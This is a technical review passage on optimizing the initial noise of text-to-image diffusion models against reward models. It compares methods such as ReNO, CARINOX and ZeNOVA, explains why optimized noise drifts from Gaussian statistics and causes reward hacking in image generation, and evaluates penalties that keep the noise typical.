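GenEval is a better check on ReNO than another preference model, because GenEval's object detector has little in common with the reward models that ReNO optimizes against. In 2024, ReNO raised the average GenEval score of all five generators.

| Generator | GenEval average | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.15 |
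| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.60 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.21 |

For FLUX-schnell, Eyring and colleagues optimized the noise with one-step generation and then used it for four-step generation. This works because noise that is good for one also tends to be good for the other. The resulting score of 0.72 was higher than the 0.68 of both the slower FLUX-dev and the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.

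Object positions improved least and remained mostly wrong. Eyring and colleagues also noticed that quite different generators ended up with similar scores, and suggested that the reward models' poor handling of relations between objects may limit the scores.

ImageSelect, a best-of-N method that uses no gradients, raised SD-Turbo's colour binding score from 0.55 to 0.72, about three quarters of the improvement that ReNO achieved.

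Eyring and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of images for about 1,000 long, complex prompts. The workers preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time. SD-Turbo with ReNO also won more than 60% of comparisons with SDXL-Turbo and with the 50-step versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. HyperSDXL with ReNO beat Stable Diffusion 3 by 54% to 46%, a narrow lead given a sampling error of about three points either way.

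The improvement was larger for attractiveness than for faithfulness to the prompt, so ReNO did not gain accuracy by making images less attractive. Eyring and colleagues caution that ratings from this platform can be noisy, and only one worker judged each pair. They also shrank SDXL's images to half their native width and height for the comparison with SD-Turbo. The study did not compare ReNO with best-of-N, so it doesn't show how much the gradients contributed.

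Kasaei and colleagues ran a smaller but more controlled study. Seven students rated images for 200 prompts on whether the objects, attributes and relations were right, without knowing which method had made each image. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ReNO raised the average from 0.46 to 0.62 on SD-Turbo and from 0.62 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo. This supports the benchmark results on prompt fidelity, but the students did not rate how natural the images looked.

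### Comparison with DOODL

Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO with DOODL on 150 attribute-binding prompts, using CLIPScore as the only reward for both. DOODL optimized the noise of 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1, and ReNO optimized the noise of SD-Turbo, a distilled version of that model.

DOODL took 20 minutes per image and used 40 gigabytes of GPU memory, while ReNO took 10 seconds and used 10 gigabytes. With all four rewards, ReNO took 20 seconds. DOODL raised CLIPScore by 0.03, while ReNO raised it by 0.12. Shape binding fell from 52.4% to 51.6% with DOODL but rose from 48.5% to 66.9% with ReNO.

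The difference in speed comes from the number of network calls, but the difference in quality is harder to interpret because the two methods also use different generators, optimizers and step limits. For example, DOODL clips every entry at 0.001, which may have kept the noise from moving far enough in 50 updates.

### More variety between seeds

Eyring and colleagues found that optimizing the noise made images for the same prompt less alike, even though every image was optimized for the same rewards. They generated images from 50 random seeds for each of 110 prompts and measured the similarity of images for the same prompt using features from DINO, a network trained on images without labels. Average similarity fell from 0.770 to 0.712 for SD-Turbo and from 0.835 to 0.763 for SDXL-Turbo.

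The corresponding 50-step models scored 0.623 and 0.700, so ReNO recovered roughly 40% to 50% of the variety missing from the one-step versions. Variety also appeared greater on a second measure, LPIPS. LPIPS is normally a distance, with lower numbers for more similar images, but Eyring and colleagues report it as a similarity. This conversion doesn't affect the DINO result.

They suspect that adversarial training reduced the variety of the one-step models' images. They guess that ReNO adds structure to the noise and moves it away from the zero mean of a Gaussian, so that the optimized noises differ more from each other than random draws do. They did not test this. If the guess is correct, the added variety comes from the same departure from typical noise that the length penalty is supposed to limit.

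### Several starting points

Optimizing from a single starting noise can get stuck. Kasaei and colleagues show ReNO runs in which a requested blue book or computer mouse never appears, no matter how many updates follow. Their method, CARINOX, optimizes five random starting noises for 50 updates each and keeps the image with the highest combined reward.

CARINOX also differs from ReNO in clipping each reward's gradient to a maximum length of 0.01 before adding the four together. ReNO clips the gradient of the whole sum, so a reward model with a very large gradient can still determine the sum's direction. In CARINOX, the average gradients were much longer than 0.01 throughout the optimization, so clipping usually gives all four rewards equal weight. Without clipping, the animals in one example had the right colours but looked waxy and anatomically wrong.

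To choose the rewards, Kasaei and colleagues compared 12 automatic scores with human ratings from T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark. They kept ImageReward and an HPS model, and added DA Score and VQA Score, which use a visual question-answering model to check whether the image matches the prompt. CLIPScore and PickScore did not rank in the top three in any of the eight categories.

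In the students' ratings, CARINOX scored 0.75 on SD-Turbo and 0.79 on SDXL-Turbo, compared with 0.62 and 0.69 for ReNO. With one starting point instead of five, CARINOX scored 0.67 and 0.74. So the new rewards and clipping accounted for some of the gain, and the extra starting points accounted for the rest.

On GenEval, CARINOX improved on ReNO by 0.03 with both generators, but its version with a single starting point just matched ReNO. The new rewards thus helped more on the benchmark whose human ratings were used to select them.

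The additional starting points also require five times as many generator calls. With the total fixed at 50 calls, two starting points with 25 updates each averaged 0.551 on T2I-CompBench++ with SD-Turbo, while one starting point with 50 updates averaged 0.554. The full method, with 250 calls, reached 0.573. Using several starting points therefore helped only when the total number of calls also increased.

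The images also became less like real photographs. Kasaei and colleagues measured this with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more similar. FID rose from 8.09 for SD-Turbo to 10.12 with ReNO and 12.93 with CARINOX. The increase from SD-Turbo to CARINOX is about 60%, which is substantial, though they call the loss minimal. It doesn't necessarily mean that people would like the images less, since preference models may score stylized pictures higher than realistic ones.

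### Newer generators and searches without gradients

ReNO's mixture of rewards also works with a newer generator, although the gain is smaller. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) uses it to train a noise correction for SANA-Sprint. The GenEval score rose from 0.67 to 0.70, or to 0.71 with HyperNoise, an earlier correction method. SD-Turbo started much lower, at 0.49. Because the correction replaces ReNO's 50 updates, the experiment tests the rewards but not the search.

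One-step generators also make gradient-free search more practical, because testing a noise takes one network call. ZeNO, the method in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization*, uses random perturbations of z to estimate a direction that increases the reward, much as ZO-SGD does. Each update uses 16 perturbed copies and then rescales z to the typical length. At 16 images per update, 200 updates require generating 3,200 images.

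ZeNO can optimize GenEval's object detector directly, which ReNO cannot. On DMD2, ZeNO raised the counting score from 0.163 to 0.950, compared with 0.838 for best-of-N with the same number of images. Best-of-N scored higher on positions, with 0.840 to ZeNO's 0.760, which Kim and colleagues attribute to ZeNO's dependence on its starting noise. Because GenEval was the reward here, these scores measure search ability and are not comparable with ReNO's held-out results.

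Chang and Ye reduced the dependence on the starting point by occasionally trying completely new noise. Their gradient-free method, ZeNOVA, reached an ImageReward score of 1.77 and a held-out PickScore of 22.40 on DMD2, both higher than ReNO's scores in the same test. When PickScore was the reward, ReNO reached the higher PickScore (23.40 against 22.64), but ZeNOVA had the higher held-out ImageReward score (0.92 against 0.54).

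They also applied ZeNOVA to rCM, a few-step video generator, using 480 evaluations for each of 30 prompts. A reward model's rating of visual quality rose from 3.49 to 6.45. In a separate run, its rating of motion quality rose from 1.37 to 3.31. Both gains are in the reward being optimized, and no held-out model or human ratings confirm that the videos improved.

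## How optimized noise stops looking Gaussian and images go wrong

The standard explanation for reward hacking in noise optimization is that the updates gradually turn z into noise that a random draw would almost never produce and that the generator was not trained on. Judging this explanation requires a description of ordinary noise, but the two obvious measures, length and probability density, both fail to identify it.

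### Typical noise

The squared length of z is the sum z₁² + … + z_D². Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). FLUX has D = 65,536 noise values, so the squared length is 65,536 give or take 362, and the length is 256 give or take 0.7. About 99.5% of draws have a length within 2 of 256. The spread of 0.7 hardly changes as D grows, so in high dimensions nearly all draws lie in a shell that is thin compared with its radius.

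Other statistics are just as predictable. The average of the 65,536 entries is nearly always within 0.01 of zero, their histogram follows the bell curve closely, and neighbouring entries are almost uncorrelated. A vector is typical noise if its length, mean, correlations and spectrum are all within the ranges found in nearly all Gaussian draws.

This definition does not specify which statistics to check, and any draw will look odd on some statistic if one tries enough of them. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) suggest that the relevant statistics are the ones a particular network has come to rely on, but add that these are difficult to list.

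### Why density is the wrong test

One might hope to measure how ordinary z is by its probability density:

p(z) = (2π)^(−D/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2)

The Gaussian density is highest at the zero vector, where it is exp(32,768) times the density at an ordinary FLUX noise draw, but no one will ever draw a vector near zero.

This is because the probability of landing in a region is its density times its volume, and there is very little volume near the centre. A thin shell of radius r has a volume proportional to r^(D−1). Halving the radius from 256 to 128 raises the density by a factor of exp(24,576) but shrinks the shell's volume by a factor of 2^65,535, or about exp(45,425). A length near 128 is therefore less likely than a length near 256 by a factor of about exp(20,849).

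Raising the probability density of z to keep it looking Gaussian would pull it towards zero, where the density is highest. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 all-zero noise with the prompt "black duck", the output showed nothing recognizable.

Density also depends only on length. A vector with all 65,536 entries equal to 1 has length 256, so it has the same density as a random draw of that length. Bodin and colleagues tried constant vectors like this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, scaled to the most likely length for each model, and both models failed to produce an image. Random draws rescaled to the same length gave realistic pictures.

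The textbook definition of a typical set in information theory has the same gap. Li (2021), in *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models*, quotes it as the condition that −log p(z)/D be within ε of the entropy per entry. For a Gaussian this simplifies to

|‖z‖²/D − 1| ≤ 2ε

which the constant vector satisfies perfectly. Li accordingly treats the right length as necessary but not sufficient.

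### A pattern that length barely registers

A less extreme example shows how much a length test can miss. Suppose we take a FLUX-sized Gaussian draw, add 0.1 to the first entry, subtract 0.1 from the second, add 0.1 to the third, and so on. If the array is stored row by row, this adds very faint stripes, each one entry wide.

The pattern adds 65,536 × 0.01, or about 655, to the squared length, which raises the length from about 256 to 257.3. This increase is less than two standard deviations, so judged by length alone, the new vector would look like a slightly long random draw.

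The discrete Fourier transform gives a very different result. It expresses z as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) derives the size of these coefficients for Gaussian noise. After division by √D, nearly all have a magnitude around 1. The coefficient for the fastest wave, which alternates in sign from one entry to the next, follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The added pattern is exactly this wave, so it changes only that coefficient, by 0.1 × 65,536 / 256 = 25.6.

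| Statistic | In a Gaussian draw | Change due to the pattern | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the entries | 0 ± 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 256 ± 0.7 | +1.3 | 1.8 |
| Average product of neighbouring entries | 0 ± 0.004 | −0.01 | 2.6 |
| Coefficient of the alternating wave | 0 ± 1 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

In an ordinary draw of this size, the largest coefficient has a magnitude of a little over 3. Even a pattern of ±0.02 would stand out, because its coefficient would be about 5.

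Tests that use only the values of the entries, and not their order, do no better than length at detecting the alternating pattern. Bodin and colleagues recommend one such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative histogram of the entries and that of a Gaussian. It correctly rejected all nine kinds of faulty noise they constructed, while checking length missed most of them. But the alternating pattern shifts the cumulative histogram by at most 0.0012, and with 65,536 entries the test needs a gap of about 0.0053 to reject at the usual 5% level.

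### The drift argument

The standard explanation of reward hacking has four premises:

1. The generator learned from typical noise.
2. Gradient ascent on the reward has no reason to keep z typical.
3. The generator makes errors when the noise is not typical.
4. The resulting images are unlike those the reward model learned from, so its scores become unreliable.

If all four hold, the score can keep rising while the image gets worse. The evidence for them is uneven.

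The safest of the four claims is that the generator learned from typical noise, since training noise comes from a Gaussian random number generator. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) points out that a diffusion model's training therefore includes only noise vectors with lengths close to √D. A small exception is that the noisiest training inputs in Stable Diffusion 1.5 still contain a faint trace of a real image, so the network did encounter some weak patterns.

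#### Whether gradient ascent leaves typical noise

Nothing in the objective favours typical noise, but z will not necessarily become atypical. In the example above, a change of length 25.6 was conspicuous because it was all in one coefficient. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 65,536 coefficients would alter each by about 0.1 and be practically invisible. Whether z becomes atypical therefore depends on whether reward gradients have a pattern. They plausibly do, because an improvement such as a brighter background requires pushing a whole region of the image the same way.

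Hwang and Sung compared the spectrum of optimized FLUX noise with that of Gaussian noise. The two differed most when the optimization included no penalty to keep the noise Gaussian. Even with the penalties then in use, some individual frequencies remained much stronger than random variation would produce.

Researchers had also seen the problem before anyone optimized diffusion noise for preference rewards. Li used two older image generators, StyleGAN2 and Glow, to reconstruct images from imperfect measurements by optimizing their input noise. The optimized noise tended to contain too many extreme values, which Li attributes to noisy data and an inaccurate model of the measurement process. A flawed reward model could plausibly have a similar effect, since in both cases the optimization would fit errors in its target.

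But how far z drifts depends on the reward. Tang and colleagues tracked an indicator P(z), which is close to zero if a Gaussian draw would almost never have a mean or correlations as extreme as those of z. P(z) fell much less when they optimized the Aesthetic Score than when they optimized brightness. They suggest this is because the Aesthetic Score tends to give broken images lower scores, so optimizing it indirectly helps keep z near typical noise.

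High rewards don't require atypical noise. The drift away from Gaussian noise is a side effect of how the optimizer updates the noise. With 200 updates on FLUX, Hwang and Sung raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.99 to 7.01 using ordinary gradients, and to 8.65 when they forced every update to have a noise-like spectrum.

#### Whether atypical noise spoils the image

Many experiments show that images can get worse when the starting noise stops looking Gaussian. *Norm-guided latent space exploration* found that image quality falls as the length of the noise vector z moves away from √D. Tang and colleagues filled the noise array with four copies of one random quarter and got a poor image. With FLUX and the prompt "A car", Hwang and colleagues got a clean picture when both the values of the entries and the spectrum matched those of Gaussian noise, and a visibly degraded one when either did not.

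Li's examples with Glow separate the possible causes of unrealistic images. All the noise arrays had a suitable norm, but one had a lopsided histogram, another had too many extreme values, and a third had visible patterns. Each produced an unrealistic image, and correcting the fault made the image realistic.

A fault in a small fraction of the noise vector's entries can be enough to cause a failure. Bodin and colleagues produced one of their nine failures by multiplying a random 1% of the entries by five, then rescaling the whole vector to the usual mean and variance.

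Still, researchers built these faults in on purpose, and optimized noise may deviate in other ways. Atypical noise can also give a good image. Bodin and colleagues ran the sampler backwards on 200 photographs to find the noise that would reproduce each one. Many of these noises failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a wide margin but still reproduced their photographs well. The defect often became visible only when the researchers blended two such noises to make an intermediate image.

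So atypical noise is a warning sign, not proof of a bad image. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that typical noise doesn't guarantee a good image either, because even a tiny change in the noise can lead to a very different image.

#### Whether the reward model's scores become unreliable

Zhai and colleagues state this premise directly, saying that reward models learn to score the original kinds of image and that their scores for other kinds can't be trusted. Their main example is weak, though. They used DNO to optimize the Aesthetic Score for a prompt asking for a fly, and got a high-scoring image with no fly in it. But the Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt, so an attractive picture without a fly would score highly even if it were entirely ordinary.

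Better evidence comes from fine-tuning. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a motion score fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and an image-quality score from 67.9 to 64.2. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in still images, where models fine-tuned on a wide range of rewards reached high scores with unrealistic images full of artifacts.

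Fine-tuning can produce images that no choice of noise could get from the original model. It is less certain how unreliable reward models become on noise-optimized images. They evidently give some broken images low scores, as Tang and colleagues observed with the Aesthetic Score. But optimization can still produce bad images even if reward models don't overrate them on average, because the optimizer will search out the ones they do overrate.

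In Hwang and Sung's run with ordinary gradients, the Aesthetic Score rose by about one point while all three held-out scores fell: PickScore from 0.219 to 0.213, HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.268 (here without the usual factor of 100), and ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.41. The noise also became atypical. These results are consistent with atypical noise making the images worse, but the held-out scores would fall in much the same way if the optimizer had exploited the fact that the Aesthetic Score doesn't depend on the prompt.

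### Two kinds of reward hacking

Tang and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution reward hacking, in which an optimizer produces images outside the generator's range, from cases where it exploits a flaw in the reward using images the generator could easily have made.

In practice, the generator's range means the images that typical noise produces for the given prompt. Strictly, it includes every image G(z), because a Gaussian gives every vector z a positive density.

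#### The ring

The clearest demonstration of leaving the range uses a toy diffusion model that generates points in the plane. Tang and colleagues trained it to spread them evenly over a ring around the origin, with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. They then optimized the noise for the reward

r(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)²

which is highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. On the ring itself, the best reward is −0.61, at about (0.85, 0.85) on the outer edge. Every point was on the ring before optimization, and after 1,000 gradient steps every point had left it. P(z) was near zero for the points that had left and high for points on the ring.

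The reward here is a formula that is correct everywhere, so the optimization had no flawed reward model to exploit. The failure came entirely from the generator, which turned atypical noise into points it had learned never to produce. The experiment therefore supports the first three premises of the drift argument but does not test the fourth.

#### The black duck

Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and took the average value of all pixels as the reward. After about 20 gradient steps, P(z) was close to zero and the duck looked more blue than black. After 50 steps, the duck was white.

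They present this as another case of leaving the range, and for this prompt it is, since typical noise with "black duck" gives black ducks. But the white duck is not a broken image, and the same model would readily make one if asked. The brightness reward also doesn't depend on the prompt, so one could equally say that the optimizer exploited a gap in the reward. The fall in P(z) doesn't show which explanation is right, because any quantity that decreases steadily during optimization would also fall as the duck gets lighter.

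To provoke the failure, Tang and colleagues chose a reward that contradicts the prompt. The speed of the change is therefore a poor guide to preference rewards, for which P(z) fell more slowly.

#### Flaws within the range

Best-of-N sampling can exploit a flaw in the reward model even with ordinary Gaussian noise, by picking the images that the model overrates.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on human-preference rewards often settle on a few styles, colours or layouts that the reward model scores highly. Each image can look normal on its own, and the problem becomes obvious only when many are seen together. Rewards that check for specific content, such as whether the requested objects are present, usually caused worse damage, including missing backgrounds and repeated structures.

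*GARDO* (2025), another study of fine-tuning, shows why keeping close to the original generator doesn't remove such flaws. Let p(x) be the probability that the original generator makes image x. If fine-tuning maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from p, with weight λ, the ideal result is the distribution

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/λ)

For two images x₁ and x₂ that the original generator is equally likely to make, p cancels out of the ratio:

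p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/λ)

Suppose x₁ is a worse image than x₂, but the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. With λ = 0.1, the fine-tuned generator will produce x₁ exp(5), or about 148, times as often as x₂. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces this to 2.7 times, but it weakens the reward's correct preferences by just as much.

Penalties that keep z typical have the same limit. If two equally typical noises produce these two images, both get the same penalty, and the optimizer will still select the noise that produces the worse image.

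## Constraints that keep optimized noise Gaussian

Researchers keep z typical with either a penalty or a projection. A penalty lowers the objective when z stops looking like Gaussian noise. A projection replaces z, or the update to z, with the nearest vector that meets certain conditions. Both control only the statistics they measure. The alternating pattern of ±0.1 from the last section is a good test of them because it barely changes the length of a FLUX-sized noise vector but stands out in its spectrum.

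### Length

The simplest penalty favours vectors whose length is common among Gaussian draws. *Norm-guided latent space exploration* proposed it in 2023, and D-Flow and ReNO use it too. The length r of a Gaussian vector has a density proportional to r^(D−1) exp(−r²/2). The logarithm of this, leaving out a constant, is

K(z) = (D − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

K is largest when ‖z‖² = D − 1, which for FLUX means a length just under 256.

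The second term is the log density of z, which on its own would pull every entry towards zero. The first term pushes outwards, and the two cancel at the typical length. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?* (Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, 2026) also rejects density alone as a penalty because it pulls z towards zero.

The alternating pattern lengthens z from 256 to 257.3, which lowers K by about 1.6. ReNO gives K a weight of 0.01, so the pattern lowers the objective by only 0.016, while ImageReward alone typically varies by about 1. The gradient of K is parallel to z, so following it only rescales the whole vector. Restoring the typical length shrinks every entry by 0.5%, which reduces the pattern's coefficient in the spectrum from 25.6 to 25.5.

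Other methods control the length directly. DOODL and ZeNO rescale z after each update. In their October 2026 paper on ZeNOVA, Chang and Ye write z as ρu, where ρ is the length and u is a direction of length 1, and update the two separately. For a step v perpendicular to u, the new direction is

u′ = cos(‖v‖) u + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

which moves u along the surface of a sphere. The length takes a small random step whose average is proportional to (D − 1)/ρ − ρ, plus a term for the reward. Since (D − 1)/ρ − ρ is the derivative of K, this is the length penalty in another form.

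Separate updates are especially useful in a gradient-free search. ZeNOVA estimates each direction from only 12 perturbed copies of z, so the estimate is mostly random. In 16,384 dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to z and therefore makes it longer. With ordinary updates, Chang and Ye saw the length of z drift out of its typical range and the images collapse. In an ablation without ZeNOVA's other two components, separate updates raised the ImageReward score from 1.40 to 1.70 but barely changed a text-rendering score.

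But any pattern can be scaled to lie on the sphere. Adding the alternating pattern to z and then rescaling z to its original length rotates it by about 6 degrees, which the constraint allows.

Controlling the length of z exactly doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking either. Chang and Ye tested MoNO, a July 2026 method that moves z along the sphere using true reward gradients. With ImageReward as the reward on DMD2, MoNO lowered the held-out PickScore from 21.43 to 21.07, nearly as much as ReNO did in the same test. On SDXL-Turbo, the held-out score rose slightly, from 22.88 to 23.02, much as it did with ReNO.

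### Mean, variance and extreme values

Two other penalties come from elsewhere in machine learning. The KL penalty measures how far a Gaussian with the mean μ and variance σ² of z's entries is from a standard Gaussian:

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

Penalizing the mean μ and variance σ² of the noise adds little to a length penalty except a check on the mean, because μ² + σ² equals ‖z‖²/D. The kurtosis penalty compares the average fourth power of the standardized entries with 3, its value for a Gaussian. This makes it sensitive to extreme values, which Li found to be too common in optimized noise.

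Neither penalty depends on the order of the entries. The alternating pattern leaves the mean unchanged and shifts the kurtosis by 0.0002, much less than the variation of about 0.02 between random draws.

### Means and covariances of shuffled noise

DNO's penalty was an early attempt to detect correlations between entries as well. Tang and colleagues cut z into m subvectors z₁, …, z_m of k entries each and compute

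M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i z_iᵀ − I‖

M₁ is the length of the average subvector, and M₂ measures how far the subvectors' covariance is from the identity matrix I. Both are close to zero for Gaussian noise. Standard results in high-dimensional statistics limit the probability that a random draw exceeds a given value M:

Pr[M₁ > M] ≤ p₁(M) = min{2 exp(−mM²/2k), 1}

Pr[M₂ > M] ≤ p₂(M) = min{2 exp(−(m/2) · max{√(1+M) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}²), 1}

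The paper prints "max" where these formulas have the outer "min". This must be a mistake, because with "max" the bounds could never fall below 1, yet the paper plots values close to zero. Hwang and colleagues repeat the mistake in their appendix.

The penalty adds γ(log p₁ + log p₂), averaged over random permutations of z's entries, to the reward. Both logarithms are zero for most Gaussian draws, so this form of the penalty acts only when z looks unusual. The indicator P(z) from the last section uses the same bounds but takes the smallest value over 100 permutations.

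#### What shuffling hides

Without shuffling, these bounds would easily detect the alternating pattern. With k = 2, every subvector of a FLUX-sized array contains one entry raised by 0.1 and one lowered by 0.1. The subvectors therefore average about (0.1, −0.1), so M₁ is about 0.14 and p₁ is around 10⁻⁷¹.

Shuffling scatters the raised and lowered entries among the subvectors, so their effects on the average almost cancel. M₁ returns to its usual size of about 0.007 and both bounds return to 1, which makes the pattern undetectable.

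The same is true of any pattern. Let f(z) be a penalty and Π a uniformly random permutation, and suppose someone first rearranges z by a fixed permutation S. Applying Π after S gives another uniformly random permutation, so

E_Π[f(ΠSz)] = E_Π[f(Πz)]

The average therefore depends only on the values in z, not on their order. Sorting the entries of a noise vector from smallest to largest would not change the penalty.

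Tang and colleagues justify the shuffling by noting that Gaussian noise remains Gaussian after a permutation, but patterned noise also tends to look Gaussian after a permutation. They describe the permutations only as randomly generated, with 100 new ones for each update. If these are drawn uniformly, the penalty controls the values in z but not their spatial patterns, apart from random effects of using a finite sample. A version that always included the original order would detect the alternating pattern.

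Some of the reported results are surprising if the shuffles are uniform. For example, P(z) was low for a noise array made of four copies of one random quarter, even though shuffling separates the copies. This is possibly because only a quarter of the values are independent, which doubles the standard deviation of the array's mean, so the mean of this particular array may have been unusual.

Tang and colleagues also found that k = 2 and k = 10 worked better than k = 1, which they attribute to correlations that k = 1 cannot measure. But uniform shuffles would hide those correlations for every k. The order of the entries has no effect on M₁ or M₂ when k = 1, whereas each shuffle gives a slightly different gradient when k is larger. The resulting random motion in z may itself help break up patterns.

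Even without shuffling, k would limit what the bounds can detect. A repeating pattern of two raised entries followed by two lowered ones cancels out in the average subvector when k = 2 but not when k = 4. Detecting longer patterns requires a larger k, but this takes more memory, and Tang and colleagues found that the bounds became less precise with k = 100.

#### Black and white animals

To test the penalty, Tang and colleagues extended the black-duck experiment. They optimized brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken", using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,000 random seeds. They used CLIPScore and a separate multimodal model to measure how well the images still matched the prompts.

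With the penalty at γ = 1, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but both measures of prompt match stayed higher throughout the optimization. In example pairs with almost equal rewards, the animals generated without the penalty were less likely to have the right colour. With the penalty, the optimizer could instead make the background almost entirely white or black, which others had done by fine-tuning.

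Brightness may be an unusually favourable test for this penalty. If brightening the whole image shifts many noise entries in the same direction, it changes their mean, and shuffling the entries leaves that change in place.

#### Preference rewards

The penalty had less effect when Tang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 or PickScore. P(z) fell more slowly even without the penalty, so they reduced γ to 0.1. The penalty then kept P(z) stable and improved the held-out scores. For example, when they optimized the Aesthetic Score, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and did not significantly change the speed of optimization.

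Hwang and Sung found a similar benefit on FLUX, where they varied the penalty's weight in 200-update runs on the Aesthetic Score. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 4 increased the held-out HPSv2 score from 0.261 to 0.298 and PickScore from 0.211 to 0.220, both about the same as without optimization. The Aesthetic Score stayed near 7.0, so the stronger penalty preserved the other scores while barely reducing the reward.

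### Neighbouring pairs

The penalty of Chang and colleagues leaves the entries in place. It compares the distribution of single entries with a standard Gaussian, and the distribution of adjacent pairs with two independent Gaussians. Both comparisons use the KL divergence, which is zero if the distributions match. Each entry belongs to several pairs, so a correction term adjusts for counting it more than once. The penalty also repeats these comparisons on copies of the noise at half and quarter resolution to find larger patterns.

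One experiment tested which parts of the penalty are necessary, starting from a strong checkerboard pattern and using the prompt "A photo of a corgi". Matching only the distribution of single entries lowered the divergence at full resolution from 1.63 to 0.001, but left it at 17.1 at one-eighth resolution, and the image was still poor. The complete penalty reduced the one-eighth figure to 0.04, close to the 0.026 of a random draw, even though it doesn't optimize at that resolution.

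A checkerboard that strong is much easier to detect than the alternating pattern of ±0.1. The weaker pattern gives adjacent entries a correlation of about −0.01, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.0001 for pairs, well below the 0.003 estimated for an ordinary noise sample. Averaging neighbouring entries to make a coarser copy would cancel the pattern. The penalty would therefore correct obvious local structure but probably miss a weak pattern that extends across the whole array.

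### The power spectrum

A Fourier coefficient combines evidence from every entry, so it can reveal a weak pattern that no small group of entries shows. The power spectrum, which consists of the squared magnitudes P_k of the normalized coefficients, also contains the average correlation at every distance. With distances wrapping around at the end of the array, the average product of entries ℓ places apart is

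r(ℓ) = (1/D) Σ P_k cos(2πkℓ/D)

If the spectrum is flat, the terms cancel for every ℓ except zero, and the entries are uncorrelated on average at all distances.

Hwang and colleagues built their 2025 penalty, MPGR, on this relation. It combines a check on the mean and length of z with a spectral term that divides the coefficients into groups of 16 and computes

L_power = average over groups of |average magnitude in the group − 0.875|

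For Gaussian noise, the expected magnitude of a coefficient is √π/2, or about 0.886, which is approximated as 0.875. Averaging over 16 coefficients lets individual magnitudes vary. A more obvious penalty, maximizing the likelihood of each coefficient separately, would push every magnitude towards the most likely value, 0.707, and remove the natural variation between frequencies. The fast Fourier transform takes only about D log D operations.

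In the original order, the alternating pattern raises the average magnitude of its group from about 0.89 to 2.43, an increase of 13 standard deviations. But FLUX has 4,096 groups, so L_power rises by only 0.4%. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee Gaussian noise, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also apply the penalty to randomly permuted copies of z, which raises the same objection as in DNO. Shuffling spreads the alternating pattern over all frequencies as extra noise. This raises every magnitude by about 0.5%, so the spectrum reveals no more than the length does. Hwang and Sung's later paper writes the spectral penalty without the permutation.

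Even so, MPGR removed a strong pattern in practice. Hwang and colleagues started FLUX from a checkerboard with the prompt "A guitar" and optimized the noise using only the penalties. After 10,000 updates, the length, KL and kurtosis penalties had left strong checkerboard artefacts. DNO's penalty left some visible structure and unnatural textures, while MPGR produced noise-like latents and a clean image in about a fiftieth of DNO's time. The random gradients from successive shuffles may have helped to remove the pattern, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the spectral target.

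#### Penalties compared on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues then compared the penalties over 500 updates optimizing the Aesthetic Score. They scaled each penalty's gradient to match the reward gradient, which makes the length penalty much stronger than in the original ReNO.

| Penalty | Aesthetic Score (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
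| None | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| KL | 8.14 | 0.42 | 0.274 |
| DNO | 8.08 | 0.64 | 0.283 |
| Length | 8.15 | 0.77 | 0.288 |
| Kurtosis | 8.05 | 0.80 | 0.292 |
| MPGR | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 |

MPGR had the best final scores, but its lead in the held-out scores was small. Hwang and colleagues say it outperformed the length and DNO penalties at every stage, but in their full results the length penalty had a slightly higher ImageReward score after 200 and 300 updates.

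The length and kurtosis penalties prevented most of the loss in the held-out scores, even though they cannot detect any spatial pattern. The KL penalty did much worse than the length penalty, although it controls almost the same quantities. The form and strength of a penalty's gradient may therefore matter as much as the statistics it measures.

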